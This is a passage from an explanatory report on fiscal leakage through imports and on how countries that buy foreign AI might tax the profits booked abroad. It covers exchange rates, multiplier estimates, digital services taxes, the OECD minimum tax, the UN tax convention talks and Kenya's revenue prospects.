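The share spent abroad also depends on what people buy. The New York Fed (2021) notes that domestic labour and capital produce almost all US services, while a significant part of spending on goods goes to imports. Imported goods still support some domestic work, because people at home transport, store and sell them. The New York Fed cites research that roughly half the retail price of imported clothing, food and other non-durable goods is domestic value added, so if a household spends $100 on an imported jacket, only about $50 leaves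 the country. The domestic share is somewhat less than half for durable goods such as appliances.

Recipients in the OpenResearch cash trial spent the extra money mostly on food, rent and transport, which suggests that less of the money paid to poorer households would go abroad than the import figures for goods imply. Hardly any rent goes abroad, but it may not create much work either, since landlords can save the money.

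Less money goes abroad with a jobs programme than with a cash transfer. If a government taxes owners 10 and uses the money to hire people in child care, the whole 10 counts as domestic output in the first round. In the most open economy in the table, owners would spend 1 less at home, so the net gain would be 9, compared with 2 for the cash transfer.

### What exchange rates and central banks change

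In the standard textbook account, extra public spending raises interest rates, which attracts foreign money. If the exchange rate floats, the currency rises, exports become more expensive and imports cheaper, and the trade balance worsens until it cancels out the extra spending. If the exchange rate is fixed, the central bank has to create more money to stop the currency from rising, and the added money supports the economic expansion.

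Ilzetzki, Mendoza and Végh (2013) tested this in *How big (small?) are fiscal multipliers?*, using quarterly data from 44 countries, ending in 2007. They counted an economy as open if its exports and imports together exceeded 60% of GDP, and estimated how much output eventually changed for each dollar of government consumption.

| Group of countries | Long-run multiplier |
|---|---|
| Trade below 60% of GDP | 1.1 |
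| Trade above 60% of GDP | −0.46 |
| Ten largest economies | About 1 |
| All smaller economies | About −0.2 |
| Fixed exchange rate | 1.4 |
| Flexible exchange rate | −0.69 |

The estimate for open economies is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it is clearly lower than the one for closed economies during the first five years. Leakage can't be the whole explanation, because the multiplier in the formula stays above zero however large m is.

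Central banks probably account for much of the rest. In the year after government consumption rose by 1% of GDP, those with flexible exchange rates raised their policy rate by an average of 0.25 percentage points, while those with fixed rates cut theirs by a cumulative 0.3 points. Ilzetzki and colleagues found only weak evidence for the textbook effect on trade, because the current account, which is mainly the trade balance, didn't worsen more under flexible rates. Born, Juessen and Müller, in *Exchange Rate Regimes and Fiscal Multipliers*, also found larger multipliers under fixed rates.

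All these estimates are for government purchases, which add more to demand than transfers do. They also come mostly from years when central banks were free to raise or cut interest rates. In a slump with rates at their floor, a central bank would have no reason to counteract a transfer, and leakage abroad would be the main loss of demand. A small member of the euro area is in a similar position at any time, because the European Central Bank wouldn't change rates for one small country.

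### France on its own, 1981 to 1983

A fixed exchange rate makes an expansion more powerful only while the government can hold the rate. France tested this in 1981, when unemployment was at a record 7.7%. The new president, François Mitterrand, introduced a budget with 27% more public spending and a $17 billion deficit, according to TIME's *France*. He also raised welfare benefits sharply, cut the working week to 39 hours, nationalised banks and industrial companies, and created a wealth tax, according to the Paris economics museum Citéco.

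France avoided the sharp recession that its neighbours went through. But its inflation rose in 1982 while theirs was falling, and its trade deficit widened quickly. The European Monetary System tied the franc to the German mark and other currencies, and France had to devalue it three times between 1981 and March 1983. Mitterrand then switched to austerity.

The episode does not clearly prove that a medium-sized country cannot expand demand alone, though it is often cited as proof. Higher minimum wages and shorter hours raised French firms' costs, so French products would have lost customers even without the extra spending. Mitterrand could also have left the monetary system and let the franc float. A transfer funded by taxes would add less to demand than his deficit did, but it would still widen the trade deficit if France's partners were cutting back at the same time.

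### What leaked from the United States, and who gained

The US payments of 2020 and 2021 caused imports to surge, because households spent heavily on goods while services were restricted. The New York Fed still found that the extra spending on consumer goods raised GDP substantially on net. The economist Joseph Gagnon told the broadcaster VOA in 2021 that perhaps as much as 30% of the extra spending could go to other countries.

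*Excess Savings and Twin Deficits* (Aggarwal, Auclert and colleagues, 2023) compares countries that borrowed more during the pandemic with those that borrowed less. By spring 2021, each extra dollar of government deficit since the start of 2020 was associated with 79 cents more private saving and a current account balance 34 cents lower. The paper's model predicted that the current account balance would be 19 cents lower. Other shocks affected trade in those months, so the difference may not mean much.

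The model implies that leakage continues long after the payments stop. Recipients spend most of the money at home, where it becomes someone else's income, and much of it ends up with rich households that save it. As households gradually spend these savings, a little more goes on imports each time. In the version for a small economy with a world interest rate of zero, foreigners eventually hold all the debt the government issued to fund the payments. A government that taxed owners instead would issue no such debt, but it would move money from savers to spenders, so the trade balance would probably still weaken.

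The money that leaks abroad still adds to output in other countries. Pain and Ollivaud (2021), of the OECD, simulated the American Rescue Plan and estimated that it could raise US output by 3% to 4% in its first full year. Output would rise by 0.5% to 1% in Canada and Mexico, and by 0.25% to 0.5% in the euro area, Japan and China.

Estimates from past data are smaller. *Better thy Neighbor?* (Blagrave, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that when a large economy raises its deficit by 1% of GDP, output in other countries rises by about 0.1% if they have idle workers and factories, and by half as much if they don't. When interest rates are exceptionally low, the effect can be four times as strong as in normal times. Government purchases raised output abroad by 0.15%, compared with 0.05% for tax cuts. Payments to households are probably more like tax cuts, because people can save them. *Output Spillovers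 from Fiscal Policy* (Auerbach and Gorodnichenko, 2013) also found larger effects when the receiving country was in recession.

If producers abroad have no spare capacity, redistributed money spent there mostly raises prices. The Federal Reserve (2022) suggests that this may have happened in the pandemic, when countries with large support programmes demanded more imports while supply abroad was limited.

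Closely connected neighbours can benefit almost as much from a stimulus as the area that receives it. McCrory studied the US stimulus of 2009 and estimated a local multiplier of 1.46 and a further 1.33 from effects on other areas, largely because firms buy parts and materials from one another. If a US state paid for its own stimulus, nearly half the gain would therefore go to other states. Congress does not face this problem because both areas are in the same country.

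### When local services start to use foreign AI

The rule that services leak less than goods may weaken as businesses adopt AI. If accountants, call centres and software firms replace staff with AI from abroad, part of what their customers pay leaves the country. Personal subscriptions matter little, because a household that spends $20 of a $1,000 monthly payment on a foreign chatbot sends only 2% of it abroad.

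Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a country whose firms can hand tasks to foreign AI agents. The country has to keep its trade balanced, so it must earn the money for the agents by selling more abroad or importing less of other things. Its national income is:

national income = (1 − a) × tradable output ÷ (g + s × b)

Tradable output is everything the country produces that it could sell abroad. Producers of tradable output pay a share a of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, and local services pay those suppliers a share b of theirs. Residents spend a share g of their money on tradable products and a share s on local services that can use AI.

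In Brazil's accounts for 2014, g was 0.364 and s was 0.354. If foreign agents took over half the tasks in those local services, b would be about 0.25. By the formula, national income would fall by 19% unless tradable output grew by 24%. Mexico's tradable output would need to grow by 21%. Exporters can provide some of this growth by using agents themselves to lower their costs and sell more, but they then also pay part of their revenue to foreign suppliers.

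This result depends on wages having fallen to the lowest level workers will accept, so that people who lose their jobs stay idle. It also depends on how the AI supplier and its customers divide the saving. With Brazil's proportions, if suppliers capture more than about 15% of the saving, wider use of agents in local services reduces the value of the country's output at constant prices, however cheap the AI is to run. For exporters and other tradable producers, the threshold is about 66%. Consumers can still gain if services become cheap enough, even while national income falls. Levy Yeyati offers these figures as comparisons of economic structure, not as forecasts for Brazil or Mexico.

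Payments to foreign suppliers also make redistribution harder. Suppose firms in the economy of 100 stop paying 10 in wages and pay a foreign AI company 10 instead. Workers spend 9 less, and no owner at home gains. Taxing owners 10 to replace the wages would restore the workers' spending, but owners would then spend 3 less. Closing that gap would take a total transfer of 15. In Levy Yeyati's model no transfer is large enough, because all residents spend their whole income in the same way, so taxes and payments can only share out the loss.

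### Partners that automate first

Countries that are slow to adopt AI can still gain from it, because imports from faster countries become cheaper. The OECD study *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to real income per person in OECD and G20 countries over ten years, or between 1% and 10% in total. The United States is near the top of the range. In the OECD's Latin American and central and eastern European members, cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain.

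But a country that relied entirely on cheaper imports would gain little. When Filippucci and colleagues simulated a country that didn't adopt AI while all others did, its exporters lost sales to cheaper competitors, and lower export earnings offset much of the benefit to consumers. Countries that export finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services lost the most competitiveness. The model keeps the share of people in work constant and leaves out AI companies' profits, so it can't show a shortage of demand. It probably also understates the losses in countries where displaced workers stay unemployed.

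The International Monetary Fund expects a similar gap between countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Impact of AI* that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. The countries that most need transfers may therefore have the least new income to tax.

AI may also make every economy more open. Projections published by eTrade for all, a partnership led by the UN's trade body, put world trade 34% to 37% higher by 2040 than it would be without AI, and world GDP 12% to 13% higher. Trade would then be about a fifth larger relative to GDP. If m rose in proportion, a country where it is now 0.1 would see it rise to 0.12 and its multiplier fall from 2.0 to 1.9. In a country where m is 0.4, it would rise to 0.48 and the multiplier would fall from 1.25 to 1.14. These changes are small compared with the existing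 difference between large and small countries.

Weak demand abroad could do more harm. Suppose a country exports 40 of the 100 it produces, and AI reduces total spending in its trading partners by 4% because they don't redistribute. If its exports fall in proportion, it loses 1.6 in sales. If two-thirds of household spending goes on imports, it would have to move 8 from owners to workers to replace those sales at home. Lower exports and higher imports would both worsen its trade balance.

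### Acting alone or together

Each government would therefore like its trading partners to redistribute, and may hope to benefit without doing so itself. Suppose two similar countries are each considering a transfer of 10 that adds 6 to household spending, 40% of it on the other country's products. Raising 10 in tax costs each economy 4, based on the estimate of 40 cents per dollar that Autor and colleagues used. If we ignore later rounds of spending, a country that pays the transfer gains 3.6 from its own households but loses 4 from the tax. If its partner pays, it gains 2.4 at no cost.

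| | B pays the transfer | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays the transfer** | A gains 2.0, B gains 2.0 | A loses 0.4, B gains 2.4 |
| **A does nothing** | A gains 2.4, B loses 0.4 | Neither gains |

Whatever B does, A is 0.4 better off doing nothing, and the same is true of B. Both would be better off if they could make a binding agreement to pay.

The dilemma disappears if less than a third of the extra spending goes abroad, because the gain at home then exceeds the cost. At Gagnon's figure of 30%, the United States would gain 0.2 by acting alone. In a slump, later rounds of spending would make acting alone more attractive. A government that values helping displaced workers for its own sake also has a reason to make transfers regardless of what its neighbours do. The problem is therefore worst for small countries that want transfers mainly to support demand.

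A country can also avoid the choice by selling abroad what its own households don't buy. Not every country can do this at once, since one country's trade surplus is another's deficit. Blagrave, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Fiscal Spillovers*, mention a long-running European debate about whether countries with excessive surpluses should spend more, partly to support growth elsewhere.

Governments acted together in the financial crisis. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, announced a fiscal expansion that would reach $5 trillion by the end of 2010, though automatic stabilisers would have produced much of that sum without any agreement. Some governments were reluctant. In December 2008 Germany's finance minister, Peer Steinbrück, complained of "crass Keynesianism", a month before his government adopted a €50 billion package. In June 2010, with unemployment still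 high in the United States and much of Europe, the G20's advanced economies promised to halve their deficits by 2013.

The crisis made coordination unusually easy. It hit nearly every country at once, interest rates were close to their floor, and governments could borrow the money instead of taxing anyone. Large countries had good reason to expand even if others didn't, so the summit is better evidence that governments can act at the same time than that they will make sacrifices for one another. AI would affect countries at different times and to different degrees, and some would gain profits that others lost. An agreement on permanent transfers would also have to last for decades, whereas the G20 countries went from expanding together to promising cuts after 14 months.

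## Can a country tax AI profits that are booked elsewhere?

When businesses buy AI from abroad, part of the gain from automation goes to foreign owners, and the businesses' own government often cannot tax it. This profit leakage reduces the revenue available to support displaced workers, and in the EU projections it was enough to turn a budget gain into a loss.

### One invoice

Suppose an insurance company replaces staff who cost it 150 a year with an AI service that costs 100. The provider spends 40 running the service and makes a profit of 60.

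The insurer deducts the 100 it pays the provider from its taxable profit, just as it used to deduct the wages. Its profit rises by 50, so at a tax rate of 25% its government collects 12.5 more. The provider's profit of 60 comes from the insurer's payment but is booked in another country. The insurer might pay the provider's sales company in Ireland, which passes 55 of the 60 as a licence fee to a sister company that holds the intellectual property in a low-tax country. Ireland can then tax only 5, and the insurer's country can tax none of the 60.

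If the provider were a domestic company taxed at 25%, the government would collect another 15. Even then, it would collect far less than before automation, when it collected 55.5 on the 150 in pay at the EU's average tax rate on wages of 37%.

The leak also makes it harder to restore demand. In the earlier example, a country paid 10 to a foreign AI company instead of its own workers, and replacing the lost spending took a transfer of 15 from domestic owners. If the government could collect 3 of the 10 from the foreign company, it would need only 10.5 from domestic owners, because taxing the foreign company doesn't reduce domestic spending the way taxing domestic owners does.

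### Residence and source

A country can tax income because the person or company that earns it is resident there, or because the income arises there. Most countries do both, so they sign treaties to avoid taxing the same income twice. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) dates the first model treaties to 1928. Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a physical presence such as an office. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there.

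The country where a technology company is based collects most of the tax. Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, which provides less than half of its revenue, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. This is arguably reasonable, since much of the research behind Google's products took place in the United States. The disagreement is over how much of the profit comes from that research and how much from access to customers elsewhere.

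Hosting the computers doesn't give a country much of the profit either. In *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?*, Kravcenko expects that if American taxes drove data centres to Latvia, most of the taxable profit would stay wherever companies kept their models, contracts and billing. Latvia could still gain investment, skilled jobs and a better electricity grid.

Under a withholding tax, the customer deducts a percentage of its payment to the provider and sends it to its own tax office, so the government doesn't have to pursue a company abroad. But treaties commonly cap such taxes on royalties and dividends at between a few percent and about 15%. A provider can also argue that its customers are buying a service, not licensing its intellectual property, in which case a treaty may bar withholding.

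### A simulated country that imports its AI

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Leonard Wossnig of University College London compares a country whose residents own the AI, like the United States, with one that buys it from abroad, like Britain. In both countries, AI companies charge a markup worth a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13% of national output.

If the owners live in the country, the 13% stays there but makes wealth more unequal. The government can reach it with ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains. If the owners live abroad, the 13% leaves every year as a licence fee, which local firms deduct from their taxable profits. Measured inequality is lower in the importing country only because the people who gain most live abroad.

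| Policy in the importing country | Revenue (share of output) | Share of capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% digital services levy | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and digital levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because the machines are in the country, but competition leaves little profit in owning them. The withholding tax takes 30% of the licence fee. The digital levy falls on all the AI sector's revenue in the country, with no deduction for costs. The amount the levy raises implies a tax base of about 37% of output, nearly three times the licence fee.

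Moving profit abroad reduces what the levy and the withholding tax collect, but moving servers abroad does not. When Wossnig lets the AI company record part of its local income in a low-tax country, revenue from the full set of taxes falls from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. A government would therefore need rules that tie the tax to what local customers pay, regardless of where the company records the income.

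The 69% foreign ownership figure is the top of a wide range. The baseline has no trade in goods, so foreigners can spend their licence fees only on the country's assets. If they took all the fees as goods instead, they would end up owning none of its capital, but the country would invest less and its output would be about a quarter lower than in the baseline.

The 13% is an assumption about a mature industry, not an estimate. For Britain it would be around $500 billion a year, or ten times OpenAI's current worldwide revenue, and the leading AI companies still make losses. The ranking of the taxes holds for markups between 10% and 40%, but it depends on lasting profits going to whoever owns the models. Growiec and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that hardware owners would eventually collect almost all the income. If they are right, a country could tax much more of the gain by hosting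 data centres.

The simulation also can't show whether profit leakage would leave a country short of buyers, because it holds output at potential. Production in the simulation doesn't fall even when workers lose their jobs.

These taxes can also reduce output. In one version of the model, AI companies offer less capability when they keep less of their profit. A digital levy combined with a withholding tax then leaves output about 22% below its untaxed level, a loss much larger than the revenue. Wossnig warns that the model amplifies lasting losses and treats the size of this effect as illustrative, but the possible loss is a reason to start with low rates.

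### If one foreign company sets the price

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what happens when a country imports AI from a monopolist. In the paper's main model, the supplier charges each firm an access fee and a usage fee. Firms that adopt AI stop employing unskilled workers, who move into the rest of the economy and push down wages there. No firm takes into account that its payments leave the country or that its layoffs reduce other people's pay.

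Their formula for the effect on the country's real income has three parts:

new real income ÷ old real income = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (new money income ÷ old money income)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the industry using AI, F is a domestic licence fee that each firm pays, φ is the AI supplier's access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. The first part is the gain from lower costs. The second is the loss of variety when the access fee reduces the number of firms. The third includes the income that leaks abroad.

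Suppose AI cuts the industry's unit costs by 25%, but money income falls by 8%. With α at 0.5, σ at 3 and an access fee half the size of the domestic one, the three parts are 1.155, 0.904 and 0.92. Their product is about 0.96, so the country ends up 4% poorer despite the lower costs.

Workers who lose their jobs to cheap AI can be hurt again if its price later rises. Goods become more expensive, but the jobs don't come back, because firms don't return to the old technology after a small price increase. Limiting only one of the fees may not help, since the supplier can raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government may need to regulate both fees and help displaced workers find productive jobs elsewhere.

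The paper doesn't study taxes on AI revenue, but its model suggests who would pay one. A monopolist usually already charges the most that firms will pay for AI, so it would lose customers if it passed on much of a new tax. Competing suppliers that charge little more than their costs would have to raise prices, so the tax would fall on local firms and consumers. A tax on foreign AI companies would therefore work best where competition is weak.

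More competition could also help the budget directly. In the simulation, it removes the licence fee and the revenue from taxing that fee, but the gain stays in the economy. If competition cut the insurer's bill from 100 to 45, the insurer's profit would rise by 105 instead of 50, and its government would collect 26 instead of 12.5. A 10% withholding tax on the original bill would have raised only 10. If the insurer passed the saving on to its customers, less of it would be taxable, but residents would still have the money. Free models from Chinese companies already put some competitive pressure on American suppliers.

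### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

A digital services tax applies to a company's digital revenue from users in a country, whatever profit it reports there. Britain introduced one at 2% in 2020. A 3% tax on the invoice of 100 would raise 3, even if the provider made a loss. Existing taxes may not cover AI. Britain's applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces, categories that don't clearly include selling access to a model.

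The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against its companies. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated the taxes in Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Austria and Turkey, and prepared 25% tariffs, then suspended them. It renewed the pressure in 2025. Since then Canada has repealed its tax, India has dropped its levy and Italy has agreed to reform its tax, according to Wossnig's June 2026 account. France wanted to raise its rate. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital taxes, Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports.

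He has a legal route for such tariffs, although the Supreme Court struck down his broader ones in February. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows them against foreign practices that the government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. *US to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (闫, 2026) describes its use in July against 60 economies over forced labour. In November the US Trade Representative made a similar finding against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). Neither case concerned digital taxes, but both show that the administration is willing to use the law widely.

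At present, the tariffs a country could face for taxing foreign AI companies are far larger than the revenue it would raise. Suppose its customers pay those companies $2 billion a year, and it exports $50 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 3% digital tax would raise $60 million. A 10% tariff would add $5 billion to the cost of those exports, though American buyers would pay part of it. If AI payments grew close to the size in the simulation, the simulated 10% levy would raise about $37 billion a year in a $1 trillion economy, which might be worth a trade dispute.

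### The reallocation deal and the minimum tax

Governments tried to replace these taxes with a common system. By 2021 more than 135 countries had agreed on a two-part plan negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

The first part would let customers' countries tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals. Profit up to 10% of a company's revenue would still be taxed under the old rules, and a quarter of any profit above that would be taxed in the countries where it makes its sales. If the AI provider earned 60 on every 100 of sales worldwide, the profit above the margin would be 50, and a quarter of that would be 12.5. At a tax rate of 25%, the insurer's country would collect 3.1, almost the same as from a 3% digital tax, but it would collect nothing while the provider made losses. This part of the plan has stalled, mainly because of American objections.

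The second part is a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million. It is in force in many countries, including EU members and Britain, which began applying it in 2024. If a subsidiary pays only 5% on its profits, the country where it is based can charge the missing 10%. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries can.

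American companies are exempt from much of the 15% minimum tax. In January 2026 the OECD-led group agreed that other countries would not apply the parent-company charge or the backstop to multinationals based in the United States, starting with their 2026 financial years. The group plans to review the arrangement by 2029. Countries can still apply their own 15% minimum to American subsidiaries on their territory, so Windfall Trust is too broad in saying that the tax does not apply to American multinationals.

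The minimum tax does little for a country that only buys AI. The extra tax would normally go to the low-tax country where the intellectual property is held. The minimum tax makes shifting profits there less attractive, but it doesn't move them to the customer's country.

### The UN tax talks

Developing countries argued that the OECD process gave them too little influence. In 2022, a group of 54 African states, led by Nigeria, began pushing for a treaty negotiated at the United Nations. Only eight countries voted against the terms for the talks: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The United States has since walked out of the talks and says it will reject the result.

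The treaty would have a main convention and two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes. An early draft of the services protocol covered online advertising, search, social media and cloud computing, according to The Next Web's *UN draft protocol would expand nations’ right to tax tech giants*. Access to an AI model would probably count as cloud computing. ICTD's *The UN tax convention draft protocol on cross border services* describes the official draft, which followed on 20 July 2026, as a treaty of 21 articles that could stand alone but leaves important questions open.

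The hardest question is what connection a company must have with a country before that country can tax it. African governments have proposed that payments from customers in the country should be enough. *Nations Concerned By Nexus For Service Fees In UN Tax Pact* (Pinner, 2026) reports that at talks in New York in August, some countries worried that several governments could then claim tax on the same fee. According to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026), those talks had reached line-by-line drafting without settling who may tax what. A revised convention text came out on 16 November, and the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* considers several of the most important questions unresolved.

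Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December. They plan three more sessions in 2027 before sending a final text to the General Assembly that September. Even if they keep to this timetable, governments would then have to ratify the treaty and change their own laws.

A treaty binds only its members, so if the United States stayed out, a country with an existing US tax treaty would still have to respect that treaty's limits. Ireland's choice would also matter if an AI company billed customers from there. In Nairobi, Ireland spoke for all 27 EU members and asked for the protocols to be optional, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of running notes on the talks. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, instead proposes in its *SC Inputs on Workstream II on Taxation of Services* (2026) that members could opt out of details such as rates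 but not of the main articles. The countries where AI companies book their profits might stay out of the convention if the protocol is strict, or join without giving up any tax if it is optional.

### A larger share for customers' countries

Windfall Trust proposes building on the OECD plan as AI becomes more important. Countries where customers live would receive up to half of the profit above the 10% margin, instead of a quarter. The minimum rate for the largest and most profitable companies would rise from 15% to perhaps 25%, which would make corporate tax progressive worldwide. The organisation roughly estimates that the higher minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year.

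A higher minimum rate would collect more from AI companies, but mostly for the countries where they or their subsidiaries are based. A larger reallocated share would help the countries that buy AI, without necessarily raising the total collected. A plan meant to help importing countries therefore needs a larger reallocated share more than a higher minimum rate.

A progressive rate on total profit is also an imprecise way to tax AI rent. A company with $100 billion in profit may be earning an ordinary 5% return on $2 trillion of capital, while a much smaller company earns 50% on its capital. Brackets based on total profit would tax the first company at a higher rate and give large companies a reason to split up. Rates based on the return on capital would target rent better.

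The Tax Justice Network (2026) asks negotiators to consider a more thorough change: dividing a multinational's profit among countries by formula. If the formula used only sales, the insurer's country could tax the whole 60 from the invoice. A formula that also counted staff and equipment would give that country less.

| Measure | Collected if the provider earns 60 | Collected if it makes a loss |
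|---|---|---|
| Existing profit tax, no local office | 0 | 0 |
| 15% global minimum tax | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of profit above the margin | 3.1 | 0 |
| Half of profit above the margin | 6.3 | 0 |
| 3% digital services tax | 3 | 3 |
| 10% withholding tax | 10 | 10 |
| Profit divided by sales alone | 15 | 0 |

*Revenue for the customer's country on an invoice of 100, with a 25% profit tax and the same profit margin worldwide.*

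All the measures that share profits need the cooperation of countries that would lose revenue, above all the United States. Windfall Trust concedes that such cooperation is unrealistic for now and presents its plan as a long-term strategy, noting that crises have made radical policies acceptable before. But the incentive to cooperate may weaken as AI grows, because the country that hosts the largest AI companies would have more revenue to lose.

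### What Kenya could expect

Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States to stop it from taxing American technology companies. In 2021 it introduced a 1.5% digital services tax on foreign providers, which raised only $5 million in 2024. That December it switched to a levy with an effective rate of 3% of revenue. Human Rights Watch reports that the two taxes together raised $12 million over one financial year, or about 20 cents per Kenyan.

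Kenya's revenue from the levy rose from $5 million to $12 million partly because the rate doubled from 1.5% to 3%. The $5 million implies taxed sales of about $330 million. The $12 million implies about $400 million if Kenya collected all of it at 3%, and more if it collected some at the old rate. Paying every Kenyan $1 a month would take roughly $660 million a year. To raise that at 3%, Kenya would need $22 billion in foreign digital sales, more than four times what its whole digital economy is expected to add to GDP in 2028.

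Taxing companies without a local office is difficult partly because a country has to find out what they sell there. For Kenya, the UN convention's rules on sharing information could therefore matter as much as new rights to tax. If Ireland told Kenya how much an AI company had billed Kenyan customers, Kenya could check the company's return. African countries, India and Brazil want the convention to include a separate article on sharing information. France, Germany and the Netherlands have questioned the need for one or would prefer to cover the subject in a protocol.

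Better tax enforcement would also raise revenue from outside the AI industry. Bajpai cites estimates that lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year to tax abuse by multinationals and wealthy individuals, equal to 49% of their public health budgets. Recovering even a small part of that would raise far more than taxing AI companies' current sales in those countries.

Rules that divide profits by sales would still give Kenya little, because its people and businesses can't spend much on AI. Kenya produces about 0.1% of the world's output. If governments shared $400 billion a year in proportion to output, which roughly tracks what countries can buy, Kenya would receive $400 million, or about $7 a person. Sharing it by population would give Kenya about $2.7 billion, or nearly $50 a person. The OECD plan and the draft services protocol concern which country may tax a company's income, and neither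 would share revenue by population. A payment based on population would be closer to foreign aid.
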